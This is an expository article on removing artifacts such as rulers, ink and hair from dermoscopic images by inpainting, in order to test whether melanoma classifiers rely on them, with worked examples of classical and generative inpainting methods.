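# Removing image artifacts by inpainting to test whether a classifier relies on them

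## What a removal counterfactual is and what it is meant to measure

Removing an artifact from an image by inpainting is a way to test whether an image classifier relies on that artifact. A classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. In dermatology, the image is usually dermoscopic, a close-up of the skin taken through a lit magnifying lens. The two labels are often melanoma, a malignant tumour, and benign lesion, a group that includes the nevus, or ordinary mole. Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images, adjusting its weights until its outputs agree with the labels, rather than writing rules for telling the two apart. Any feature of the images that improves this agreement can affect the classifier's output, even if it has nothing to do with the disease.

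A ruler is one artifact a classifier might rely on. Clinicians sometimes place one beside a lesion to record its size, so it appears in the photograph. Suppose a classifier gives a melanoma probability of 0.70 for a mole with a ruler next to it. A dermatologist who has to act on that number would want to know whether the ruler changed it, and by how much.

The ruler is an artifact, meaning something in the image that is not part of the subject. Other examples are hairs, ink marks, colour charts, watermarks and the drains visible in some chest X-rays. An artifact can become a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A classifier can use a shortcut in place of signs of the disease.

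The user sets a decision threshold, for example a probability of 0.5, and treats every image above it as melanoma. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that score below it. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) used both measures to test a market-approved classifier on 130 lesions, 107 nevi (moles) and 23 melanomas. The classifier assessed each image unaltered and then with each of six scale bars from different manufacturers digitally laid over it. On the unaltered images, sensitivity was 87.0% and specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six scale bars lowered specificity to between 43.9% and zero, and at zero the classifier called every mole a melanoma. None of the six changed sensitivity significantly, so a test on melanomas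 alone would have missed the problem.

Winkler and colleagues could add a ruler to a clean photograph and compare the two versions. This comparison is not possible for most images in a clinic's archive, because they already contain a ruler and nobody took a second picture without it.

### Why comparing groups of images does not settle the question

Comparing a classifier's average output on archive images with and without a ruler doesn't isolate the ruler's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. If clinicians tend to measure the lesions that worry them, the images with rulers will include a higher proportion of melanomas, and even a good classifier will return higher probabilities for that group.

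The size of this effect depends on how strongly artifacts correlate with the diagnosis. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, annotated seven kinds of artifact by hand in two widely used collections, 2,594 images from the ISIC 2018 challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. They then computed the Spearman correlation between each artifact's presence and the diagnosis. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the artifact is more common in malignant lesions. They also trained a separate network to detect each artifact and scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the artifact above a random image without it (50% is guessing).

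| Artifact | Correlation with malignancy | AUC of a network trained to detect it (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.10 | 98.2% |
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 95.6% |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | 85.3% |
| Ink markings | −0.07 | 97.8% |
| Hair | −0.08 | 94.0% |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 93.4% |
| Colour patches | −0.13 | 98.2% |

The correlations are weak. If half of all images were malignant and half contained a ruler, a correlation of 0.10 would put a ruler in 55% of the malignant images and 45% of the benign ones. That is still enough to distort a comparison between images with and without rulers. A hypothetical classifier that ignores rulers and returns 0.8 for every melanoma and 0.2 for every benign lesion would average 0.53 on the images with a ruler and 0.47 on those without. The difference of 0.06 would come entirely from the higher share of melanomas among the images with rulers.

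The weak correlations also don't show that the classifier ignores the artifacts. The right-hand column shows that networks detect these artifacts easily, so a classifier could use them. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for how a classifier could be biased when no single artifact is strongly correlated with the label. It might combine several weak correlations, or it might use differences in equipment and procedure that machines can detect but people cannot. They think the second is more likely. They also split the annotated images so that the correlations were stronger in the training set (0.41 for rulers) and reversed in the test set. An Inception-v4 network trained on that split reached an AUC of only 52.6% on the test images. This is good evidence that networks learn to use artifacts when the artifacts help predict the label in the training data. But the split shifts all seven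 artifacts together and requires training a new network, so it cannot show whether a hospital's existing classifier responds to rulers.

Comparing benign images that have an artifact with benign images that lack it would remove the difference in diagnosis but leave the other differences. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled the same seven artifacts in 20,211 images from three public collections. Rulers appear in 20.3% of their ISIC-2019 images and in none of the PH2 images, which come from a single Portuguese hospital. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of the PH2 images and 1.7% of those in the third collection, Derm7pt. An image often contains several artifacts. A set of images with rulers therefore also comes from particular clinics and cameras, and has its own mix of hair, gel and ink.

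Careful matching can make groups of images more comparable, but it only balances the features that were measured, and only as accurately as they were measured. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, needed groups of images that differed in only one feature. When they split images by their score for blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue area that can indicate melanoma, the groups differed more in their blood vessel scores (1.22 standard deviations) than in their veil scores (0.33). For four other features, they then paired images one to one, so that no score except the intended one differed by more than 0.158 standard deviations. But when they used a second scoring model, some of the supposedly balanced features still differed by up to 0.90. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals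 for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, conclude more generally that a performance gap between images with and without a suspected shortcut may hint that the classifier relies on it, but other differences between the groups could always explain the gap.

### Erasing the artifact from the image itself

Comparing two versions of the same image avoids this. The same classifier processes the original photograph with the ruler and a copy with the ruler removed. The patient, lesion, camera and lighting are the same in both, so any difference between the two outputs comes from the edit.

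The edit needs two ingredients. The first is a mask, a map that marks which pixels to replace: 1 for the pixels of the ruler, 0 for everything else. The second is the fill, the content that goes into the marked pixels. Inpainting is the computation that produces the fill, usually by working out from the surrounding skin what would fit in the hole. Write m for the mask, g for the fill, x for the original image and x′ for the edited one. In the ideal case, at every pixel i,

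x′ᵢ = gᵢ where mᵢ = 1, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ where mᵢ = 0.

The result x′ is a removal counterfactual, a copy of the image with the artifact removed and everything else meant to be unchanged. Weng and colleagues describe a counterfactual in general as how things would have looked if one factor had been different. In research on image classifiers, the word more often refers to an image altered until the classifier's prediction changes. A removal counterfactual is made without regard to the prediction. The editor removes the ruler, leaves the lesion alone, and then checks what the classifier predicts.

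For an image x, the classifier returns a melanoma probability f(x). The prediction gap is f(x) − f(x′), the output on the original image minus the output on the removal counterfactual x′. If the classifier returns 0.70 with the ruler and 0.40 without it, the gap is +0.30, and the simplest interpretation is that the ruler contributed 0.30 towards melanoma.

One image is weak evidence about a classifier, so researchers compute the gap for every image in a test set and summarise the gaps in one of three ways. The signed mean averages the gaps, keeping their signs. The absolute mean averages their absolute values. The flip share is the proportion of images whose two outputs fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

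| Image | f(x), with ruler | f(x′), ruler removed | Gap | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | melanoma becomes benign |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.20 | benign becomes melanoma |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | unchanged |
| D | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | unchanged |

The four gaps add up to zero, so the signed mean is zero. Their absolute values add up to 0.80, which gives an absolute mean of 0.20. Two of the four decisions flip, so the flip share is 50%.

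The absolute mean is zero only if every gap is zero. Any edit shifts the classifier's output slightly, up for some images and down for others, and these shifts cancel in the signed mean but not in the absolute mean. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the absolute mean is about 0.04 whether the test set has a hundred images or ten thousand, while the signed mean shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. An absolute mean of 0.04 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a value editing alone would produce.

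The signed mean has the opposite weakness. If a ruler raises the output for some lesions and lowers it for others, the changes can average to zero even though they matter a great deal to the patients concerned. The flip share is the closest of the three to a clinical consequence, but it depends on where the threshold sits and how many images lie near it. Each measure leaves something out, so it makes sense to report more than one. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) erased colour charts from images of benign lesions and reported the absolute mean, the share of images that moved in the harmful direction, and the share that crossed the threshold.

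The size of the measured change also depends on the scale. Probabilities cannot go above 1, so a probability of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. Some researchers, including Rahman and colleagues, therefore measure changes in the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. An increase of 0.49 logits raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises one of 0.98 only to 0.988.

### The two parts of the gap

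So far the argument has treated x′ as if it were the photograph that the camera would have taken without the ruler. It is not. Call that photograph x∗: same lesion, same moment, same light, no ruler and no shadow of a ruler, and real skin where the ruler lay. For an archive image x∗ does not exist and nobody can recover it. It is still useful to write it down. Subtract f(x∗) from the prediction gap, add it back, and group the terms:

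f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − f(x∗)] + [f(x∗) − f(x′)]

This is algebra, so it holds for any classifier and inpainting method. The first bracket compares the classifier's output on the photograph with the ruler to its output on the true photograph without it. This difference answers the dermatologist's question, and it alone is reliance on the artifact. The second bracket compares the output on the true photograph without the ruler to the output on the edited copy. Neither image should contain a ruler, so this difference is the effect of imperfections in the editing.

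The test measures only the sum of reliance and the editing effect. A gap of 0.30 could be 0.30 of reliance and no editing effect, or 0.10 of reliance and 0.20 of editing effect. The two can also cancel. If the ruler raises the classifier's score by 0.30 and the fill looks suspicious enough to raise it by the same amount, the test will show no gap.

Averaging does not separate the two brackets. The signed mean of the gap is the sum of their signed means, so an editing effect that leans in one direction shifts the result. The mean absolute gap is at most the sum of their mean absolute values, and it can be smaller because the brackets can partly cancel.

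In one experiment, x∗ did exist, or nearly did. Two years before the ruler study, Winkler's group photographed 130 lesions with and without ink from a surgical skin marker for *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The first bracket could therefore be measured directly. Healio's news report on the study, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), gives the classifier's mean melanoma probability for the benign nevi as 0.16 without ink and 0.54 with it, a signed mean of 0.38. The classifier called 15.9% of the unmarked nevi melanoma and 54.2% of the marked ones.

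The group also tried removing the ink by cropping the marked images down to the lesion. The classifier then called only 2.8% of the nevi melanoma, far fewer than in the photographs taken without ink. If f in the identity is the share of nevi called melanoma, the gap between marked and cropped images is 51.4 percentage points. The ink accounts for 38.3 of these, and the cropping accounts for the other 13.1, which is the second bracket. Without the ink-free photographs, one would have attributed the whole gap to the ink and overstated its effect by about a third. Cropping is a cruder edit than inpainting, since it removes the surrounding skin and probably changes the lesion's scale in the network's input, so the 13.1 points can't be carried over to other methods.

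Experiments like these are rare because it is often hard to get the same image with and without an artifact. A photographer can take a picture before and after applying ink, and a programmer can paste a scale bar onto a clean image. A cardiac pacemaker in a chest X-ray is much harder to add or remove convincingly, as Weng and colleagues point out. Nor would a hospital remove a patient's pacemaker just to take a second X-ray.

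The first bracket measures how far the output depends on the artifact, but not how that dependence arose. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 5,512 skin images without dark corners, the black rims that a round lens can leave around a photograph. When they tested it on images with large dark corners, its sensitivity was 0.99 and its specificity 0.01, so it classified nearly every image as melanoma. The network cannot have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, because its training images had none. More likely, it had learned that melanomas are dark. For such a network, the first bracket would probably be large even though there was no shortcut in the training data to learn.

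### Four premises

Researchers who report a prediction gap as reliance assume that the second bracket is close to zero. This assumption can fail if the edited copy x′ differs from the true photograph x∗, either outside the mask or inside it.

Outside the mask, the two images agree if the mask caught everything that the artifact brought with it, and if the editing left the remaining pixels alone. Inside the mask there is no hope of exact agreement, since the fill is invented and the real skin is unknown. The most one can ask is that the differences have no bearing on the diagnosis, and that the classifier does not respond to them for some other reason. That makes four premises:

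1. The mask covers the whole artifact, including its edges and its shadow.
2. The fill neither destroys nor invents diagnostic content.
3. Nothing outside the mask changes.
4. The classifier does not react to the fill as such.

If the mask misses a strip of the ruler, x′ still contains part of a ruler and x∗ does not. The classifier may respond to that part much as it did to the whole ruler, which would make the gap too small.

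Inpainting can alter diagnostic content when the artifact lies across the lesion or close to its border. The fill may smooth over an irregular edge that would have pointed to melanoma, or extend a patch of pigment into clear skin. Pewton and colleagues ask whether inpainting is a friend that removes artifacts or a foe that removes important features, and they note that there is no ground truth to check it against. When they filled in large dark corners with an older inpainting method named after Telea, specificity rose from 0.01 to 0.50 while sensitivity fell from 0.99 to 0.72. The classifier may have detected some of the lost melanomas only because of the dark corners, and it may have missed others because the fill removed a real sign of disease.

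The premise that the rest of the image is unchanged holds by definition in the formula for x′ above. But some inpainting methods recompute the entire image and slightly alter pixels everywhere, including on the lesion, so the formula does not describe the x′ they produce.

The premise about the fill itself concerns details that mean nothing to a dermatologist. Inpainted skin can be a little too smooth, or lack the grain that a camera's sensor leaves in a real photograph. A person would not notice, but a neural network may respond to it. Two networks trained on the same images may respond differently, so this premise can hold for one classifier and fail for another on the same edited images.

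The smaller the gap, the closer to zero the second bracket has to be. An editing effect of 0.02 hardly matters when the gap is 0.30, but it could be most of the result when the gap is 0.03.

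## Filling a hole from the surrounding pixels

The oldest inpainting methods use only the photograph. They calculate each missing pixel from known pixels nearby, or copy a piece of skin from elsewhere in the image. Dermatology researchers still use them to remove hairs and ruler marks. Each method is a short, explicit calculation, so one can trace exactly how it replaces the artifact.

### DullRazor

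*Dullrazor®* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 1997) describes a program that erases thick dark hairs from images of moles. The hairs interfered with another program that traced the mole's outline, so DullRazor removed them first. *Measuring Border Irregularity and Shape of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Lee, 2001) gives the full procedure.

DullRazor finds hairs with morphological closing, which makes two passes over the image using a short line segment centred on each pixel in turn. The first pass replaces every pixel with the brightest value along its segment, and the second replaces every pixel of that result with the darkest value along its segment. Together they fill in dark stretches shorter than the segment and leave longer ones unchanged. Suppose skin has a brightness of 180, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a vertical hair 5 pixels wide has a brightness of 60. A horizontal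 segment of 11 pixels centred anywhere on the hair reaches skin, so the closing raises the hair to 180. A lesion 200 pixels wide stays dark because the segment fits inside it.

Hairs run in all directions, so Lee applies four segments (horizontal, vertical and both diagonals) and keeps the brightest of the four results. He then compares this with the original image; in the example, they differ by 120. DullRazor marks a pixel as hair if the difference exceeds 24 in the red, green or blue channel, a threshold Lee chose by trying it on many images with thick dark hair. DullRazor therefore misses a pale brown hair only 20 levels darker than the skin. It also misses a hair brighter than the skin, because closing does not change it. In *Skin Hair dataset*, Jaworek-Korjakowska, Wojcicka and colleagues describe DullRazor as effective only on thick, dark hairs.

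The program then checks the shape of the marked area by drawing four straight lines through each marked pixel and extending them until they leave the area. It treats the pixel as noise and unmarks it unless the longest line is over 50 pixels and the others are under 10.

The fill comes from the shortest of the four lines, which crosses the hair. DullRazor takes one hair-free pixel on each side, with values I₁ and I₂ at distances d₁ and d₂, and mixes them so that the nearer one counts for more:

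I = (I₁ × d₂ + I₂ × d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

If the skin has a brightness of 180 on one side and 120 on the other, and the missing pixel lies 2 pixels from the brighter side and 4 from the darker, its new value is (180 × 4 + 120 × 2) / 6 = 160.

This leaves thin lines along the edges of the hair. To soften them, DullRazor widens the mask by two pixels on every side and replaces each pixel in the widened mask with the median of the 5 × 5 block around it. The smoothing also alters a narrow rim of skin outside the original mask.

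Faded hair lines remain even after this step, and Lee says the program is named for them. He left them in because removing them would also have removed too much fine detail. They have little effect on a traced outline, but a classifier may still respond to them. Lee also says that the pixels under a hair cannot be accurately reconstructed from a single photograph, and suggests that anyone analysing texture use the widened mask to locate the altered pixels.

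### Telea's fast marching method

DullRazor interpolates in only one direction. Wighton, Lee and Atkins showed in *Dermascopic hair disocclusion using inpainting* (2008) that this fails when brightness changes at an angle to the hair. If a lesion border crosses a vertical hair at 45 degrees, then in the rows where the hair hides the border, one end of the interpolation line lies on the lesion and the other on clear skin. DullRazor fills the gap with an even gradient, which blurs the sharp border. Many overlapping hairs make the problem worse because it is hard to find a sensible direction to interpolate in.

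*An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method* (Telea, 2004) describes an algorithm that computes each missing pixel from the known pixels in its neighbourhood. The user supplies a mask marking the hole. The algorithm calculates T, each pixel's distance from the edge of the hole, and fills the pixels in order of increasing T, from the edge inwards. Each filled pixel counts as known when the algorithm computes the next.

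To fill a pixel p, the algorithm asks what each known neighbour q would predict for it. The prediction is the brightness at q plus the change one would expect between q and p if the local slope of the brightness, ∇I(q), continued. The new value is a weighted average of these predictions:

I(p) = Σ w(p,q) [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

The weight w is the product of three factors. Let N be the direction in which T increases, which points straight into the hole, and let |p − q| be the distance between pixels p and q.

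- dir = N · (p − q) / |p − q|, which favours neighbours directly behind p as the filling advances.
- dst = 1 / |p − q|², which favours near neighbours.
- lev = 1 / (1 + |T(p) − T(q)|), which favours neighbours at a similar distance from the edge of the hole.

This example calculates the value of one pixel by hand. The hole starts at column 4 and continues to the right. The skin darkens steadily towards the hole, except for one pixel in row 3 that is 6 levels darker than the pixels above and below it.

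| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 172 | 166 | 160 | hole |
| Row 2 | 172 | 166 | 160 | hole |
| Row 3 | 172 | 166 | 154 | p |
| Row 4 | 172 | 166 | 160 | hole |
| Row 5 | 172 | 166 | 160 | hole |

With a neighbourhood radius of 2 pixels, four known pixels contribute. T is 1 at p, 0 in column 3 and −1 in column 2. Telea estimates the slope at q from the pixels on either side of it. When q is in column 3, the pixel to its right is missing, so this example uses the change from column 2 to column 3 instead.

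| Known pixel q | Prediction for p | dir × dst × lev | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 3 | 154 − 12 = 142 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 | 0.500 |
| Row 2, column 3 | 160 − 6 − 3 = 151 | 0.707 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.177 |
| Row 4, column 3 | 160 − 6 − 3 = 151 | 0.707 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.177 |
| Row 3, column 2 | 166 − 18 = 148 | 1 × 1/4 × 1/3 | 0.083 |

Dividing the sum of the weighted predictions, 136.7, by the sum of the weights, 0.937, gives p a value of 146. Without the dark pixel, all four predictions, and therefore p, would have been 154, so a deviation of 6 levels at the edge of the hole lowered the fill by 8. If that dark pixel were the faint edge of a hair's shadow, the algorithm would have carried the shadow into the hole, which is one reason researchers often widen their masks.

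Suppose a lesion border runs into the same hole at a right angle, with skin of brightness 180 above it and a lesion of brightness 80 below. The step across the border is 100 in the known pixels, and the same calculation gives 81 in the first filled column and 72 in the second. The border continues in the right direction but loses sharpness, because the algorithm calculates each new column partly from columns it has already blurred.

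The result is worse if the lesion's border runs along the inside of the hole, with lesion visible on the left and skin on the right. Dark values spread in from one side and light values from the other until they meet halfway. The filled border follows the middle of the hole, whatever path the real one took, so the filled image loses any irregularity in that part of the border, which is a sign of melanoma.

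Telea reports visible blurring in holes more than 10 to 15 pixels thick, especially where a sharp edge meets the hole at a shallow angle. The method's main advantage was speed. It filled about 15% of an 800 × 600 image in under three seconds on an 800 MHz computer, while an earlier method with nearly identical results took at least two and a half minutes.

### Continuing lines of equal brightness

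That slower method belongs to a family based on isophotes, lines that join points of equal brightness, like the contour lines on a map. Many isophotes run close together at the border of a lesion. Bertalmío, Bertozzi and Sapiro's *Navier-Stokes, Fluid Dynamics, and Image and Video Inpainting* (2001) used the equations of fluid flow to continue these lines into the hole.

They start from the Laplacian of the brightness, ΔI, which measures how far a pixel differs from the average of its immediate surroundings. In a good fill, they propose, this quantity should stay constant along each isophote. Write ∇⊥I for the direction of the isophote, at right angles to the steepest change in brightness. The condition is then

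∇⊥I · ∇(ΔI) = 0

A steady two-dimensional flow without friction obeys the same equation, so each quantity in the image has a counterpart in the fluid.

| Fluid | Image |
|---|---|
| Stream function, whose level lines the flow follows | Brightness I |
| Velocity | Isophote direction ∇⊥I |
| Vorticity, the local rotation | Laplacian ΔI |
| Viscosity | Smoothing that tries to spare sharp edges |

The algorithm carries the Laplacian from the edge into the hole along the current isophotes, then solves for the brightness values that have this Laplacian and match the known pixels at the edge. The new brightness changes the isophotes, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the fill stops changing. Bertalmío and colleagues designed their equations to match both the brightness and the direction of the isophotes at the edge. Simpler equations can usually match only one of these, which leaves a visible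 jump or kink.

The known pixels don't determine the fill. Bertalmío and colleagues prove this for the case without viscosity by constructing different bull's-eye patterns inside a hole that all satisfy the equation and agree with the same surroundings. The equation therefore can't be used to tell which pattern is closest to the original skin. With strong enough viscosity and a smooth boundary, there is a single steady solution, but the viscosity also blurs the fill.

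Wighton and colleagues drew black lines on an image of a benign mole and compared how well DullRazor and an earlier isophote method from Bertalmío's group removed them. The isophote method had about a quarter less error per pixel on average. They deliberately chose a method that does not generate texture. They argue that texture methods produce more convincing pictures but make larger assumptions about what was hidden, which could bias later analysis. The same argument applies to classifier tests, although skin without texture can also be unusual input for a network.

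### Copying patches

Exemplar-based filling does supply texture. *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting* (Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama, 2004) presents an algorithm designed to remove large objects. The algorithm takes a small square patch that straddles the edge of the hole, searches the rest of the image for the patch that best matches the known part, and copies the corresponding pixels into the missing part. It then repeats this with another patch on the new edge.

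The filling order matters because a poor early copy can affect later ones. Criminisi's method in *Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Inpainting* gives each pixel a confidence value and fills the best-supported places first. Original pixels have a confidence of 1. If 15 of the 25 pixels in a 5 × 5 patch are original, the pixels copied into the patch receive a confidence of 15/25, or 0.6. Patches that include these copied pixels score lower, so they are filled later.

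The copied pixels have the photograph's colours, pores and grain because they come from it, but they can also include things that do not belong in the hole. If the mask misses one tick mark of a ruler, the search may copy that mark into the hole. If the hole lies over the lesion, the algorithm may repeat a dark dot from elsewhere in the lesion, and a classifier could treat the copy as a second dot. According to Kitware's *A Greedy Patch-based Image Inpainting Framework*, which documents a public implementation, such a fill typically has no right answer, and people usually judge it only by how realistic it looks.

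### Which method suits which artifact

A thin hair on smooth skin is the easiest case. Under a hair 5 pixels wide, no missing pixel is more than 3 pixels from visible skin, and the skin on both sides is nearly the same, so any of these methods will work if the mask is right. Getting the mask right is often harder than filling the hole. Wighton and colleagues found that both of the methods they compared looked much worse on real hairs than on drawn ones. They attributed this to the detection of the hair pixels, possibly including the soft shadow at the hairs' edges.

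Hair is harder to remove when it crosses a pigment network, a mesh of fine brown lines that dermatologists examine for signs of melanoma. DullRazor ignores the direction of those lines. Telea's method and the isophote methods can extend a line that reaches the edge of the hole, but they cannot recreate a junction entirely under the hair. Patch copying can produce a complete and convincing mesh, but its gaps and junctions come from another part of the lesion.

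DullRazor can't remove a wide ruler because its shape check rejects anything so broad. In a hole 100 pixels across, the middle is about 50 pixels from any real skin. Telea's neighbourhoods usually have a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, so his formula would calculate the middle entirely from pixels it had already filled in, leaving a featureless blur. Patch copying is the best classical option here, as long as there is enough clear skin to copy from. Thin ruler marks printed across the skin are more like hairs, and *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (Jahanifar, Zamani Tajeddin and colleagues, 2017) fills both with a fast marching method.

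Rulers often run off the side of the photograph, which leaves a hole at the image edge with no known pixels beyond it. DullRazor then has no second pixel to interpolate towards, and Telea's formula can only extrapolate from the known pixels on the inner side. In the worked example, the skin darkened by 6 levels per pixel. Continuing that slope across 20 pixels would darken the fill by 120 levels, even if the real shading stopped after five pixels. Dark corners create the same kind of hole, so the mixed results that Pewton's group had with Telea's method are not surprising.

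### Repeatability and current use

None of these methods needs training images, so their fills can't be influenced by what melanomas usually look like. They are also deterministic, so a second laboratory with the same image, mask and settings will get the same fill and can reproduce a prediction gap exactly. The settings affect the fill. Wighton and colleagues ran 4,000 iterations, alternating 100 steps of inpainting with 2 of smoothing, and said they had spent very little time tuning these numbers.

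Telea's method, the Navier-Stokes method and patch copying change only the pixels inside the mask. The rest of the image therefore stays the same, as the test assumes, unless someone adds a smoothing step like DullRazor's that also alters pixels outside the mask.

Recent skin-image research increasingly uses the classical methods as baselines. In 2022, Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues compared two traditional methods, Telea's and Navier-Stokes, with two neural networks on 252 images with artificial hair. They also surveyed 38 papers on computer-aided skin diagnosis and found that only seven mentioned removing artifacts or enhancing the images. *Hair removal in dermoscopic images using SegFormer and inpainting*, by Ollamberganov, Utemuratov and colleagues (June 2026), uses a trained network and compares its results with those of DullRazor and of inpainting based on differential equations,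 the family that includes the Navier-Stokes method.

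## Filling a hole with a trained generative model

A trained inpainter fills a hole using patterns learned from many other images, as well as the pixels around the hole. It can therefore do things the classical methods cannot, such as drawing a new pigment network across the middle of the hole left by a wide ruler. But the fill also depends on the training images, so if they often show a ruler beside a melanoma, the inpainter can learn that association.

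### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network takes a masked image and its mask, and produces a filled image in a single pass. To train it, developers hide part of each complete image and adjust the network's weights so that its fills come closer to what they hid. They therefore don't need photographs of the same skin with and without a ruler.

*Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* (Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, 2021) presents LaMa, one of the most widely used of these networks. Its input is the red, green and blue channels with the hole blanked out, plus the mask as a fourth channel. An ordinary convolutional layer combines each pixel with its close neighbours, often in 3 × 3 blocks, so in the middle of a wide hole the early layers have only missing pixels to combine. LaMa adds layers that use a Fourier transform, which expresses the whole image as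 a sum of waves. Each wave spans the full image, so even the early layers can use pixels far from the hole. This makes LaMa good at continuing repeated patterns such as bricks and fences. That should help it fill in a pigment network, which is also a repeated pattern, but it may also continue the tick marks on a ruler if the mask leaves some of them visible.

*Image Inpainting via Generative Multi-column Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2018) introduces GMCNN, which handles distance by running three parallel branches that each cover areas of a different size. A shared decoder merges their results into one image, and GMCNN then copies the original pixels back outside the mask. LaMa's network also outputs a complete image. It learns to reproduce the visible pixels but may not do so exactly, so the original pixels outside the mask must be copied into its output too.

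The fill depends on the loss used to train the model. A reconstruction loss measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the fill and the hidden original. Suppose a hidden pixel lies in a pigment network. Among training images with the same surroundings, it falls on a brown line (brightness 100) in 40% of cases and in a lighter gap (brightness 180) in the other 60%. The value with the lowest average squared error is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 180 = 148, while the value with the lowest average absolute error is 180. If the same odds hold throughout the hole, squared error produces an even tan patch and absolute error produces pale skin with no lines, so neither fill looks like a pigment network.

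An adversarial loss corrects this by adding a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell filled regions from real ones. The inpainter's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its fill as real. An even tan patch is easy to detect, so the inpainter learns to draw lines and gaps. But the adversarial loss doesn't reward putting them where the real ones were, so the fill can show a convincing pigment network that the patient never had.

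Both inpainters combine several losses. Wang and colleagues weight the reconstruction loss more heavily near the edge of the hole, where the surroundings leave fewer plausible fills. They train with this loss alone at first, then add an adversarial loss and a texture loss that encourages the fill to contain the same variety of small patterns as the original. Suvorov and colleagues use a perceptual loss instead of a pixel-wise one. It compares the fill and the original using features from another trained network, so shifting a line by a few pixels increases the loss only slightly.

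### Diffusion on pixels

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in small steps. To train one, developers add a known amount of random noise to real images:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the clean image and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The step number t runs from 1 to T, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 along the way, so x_T is almost pure noise. A network, written ε_θ, receives xₜ and t and learns to predict ε. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise:

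xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) [xₜ − βₜ ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)] + σₜ z

The number βₜ sets how much noise step t adds during training, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step t. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σₜ.

None of this involves a hole. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, showed how to inpaint with such a model without retraining it. At every step they keep the model's output inside the hole and replace everything outside it with the original photograph, noised to the same level. With a mask m that is 1 inside the hole, the update is

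known = √ᾱₜ₋₁ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) ε

xₜ₋₁ = m ⊙ generated + (1 − m) ⊙ known

where "generated" is the result of the denoising step above and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Suppose a visible skin pixel has a value of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ᾱₜ₋₁ is 0.64. Its noised value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6ε, which is 0.02 if ε happens to be −0.5. At the final step ᾱ₀ is 1, so the original pixels return exactly. (The RePaint paper prints ᾱₜ in the first line. The matching level, t − 1, appears in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which uses RePaint to fill dead regions in particle-detector data.)

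Lugmayr and colleagues found that this update alone gave fills with the right texture but the wrong content. In a photograph of a dog, it filled the hole with fur that matched the coat but made no sense there. This happens because the update merges the hole with a noised photograph that doesn't depend on what the model has drawn. The next denoising step adjusts the two parts to each other, but then a newly noised copy of the photograph replaces the surroundings again. Later steps also change the image less, so early mismatches become harder to correct. In a skin image, a lesion's border might stop at the edge of the hole.

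Their remedy is resampling. After merging, they add noise again to return from step t − 1 to step t, and repeat the denoising:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε

Some of the generated content remains after noise is added, so each repeat starts with a hole that fits its surroundings a little better. The final version uses 250 noise levels, goes back 10 levels at a time, and makes 10 passes over each stretch.

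They also checked whether the extra computing time alone explained the improvement, using 32 images and LPIPS, a learned measure of the difference between two pictures. The distance from the original was 0.168 with 250 plain steps. Using 1,000 smaller steps reduced it only to 0.161, while 250 steps with resampling, which take the same computing time, reduced it to 0.134.

Because the model never trains on masks, it can fill a hole of any shape. This suits tissue sections, where damage is irregular. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023) uses RePaint on images of cells in the human brain. It masks the artifact or missing part and repeats each step five times.

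RePaint's fills are only approximate samples from the model's learned distribution of what could fill the hole. In *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) proved for a simplified linear model that a misalignment in the algorithm biases the result and hampers recovery of the true image. They proposed a corrected version that recovers the true image in that setting.

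### Diffusion on a compressed image

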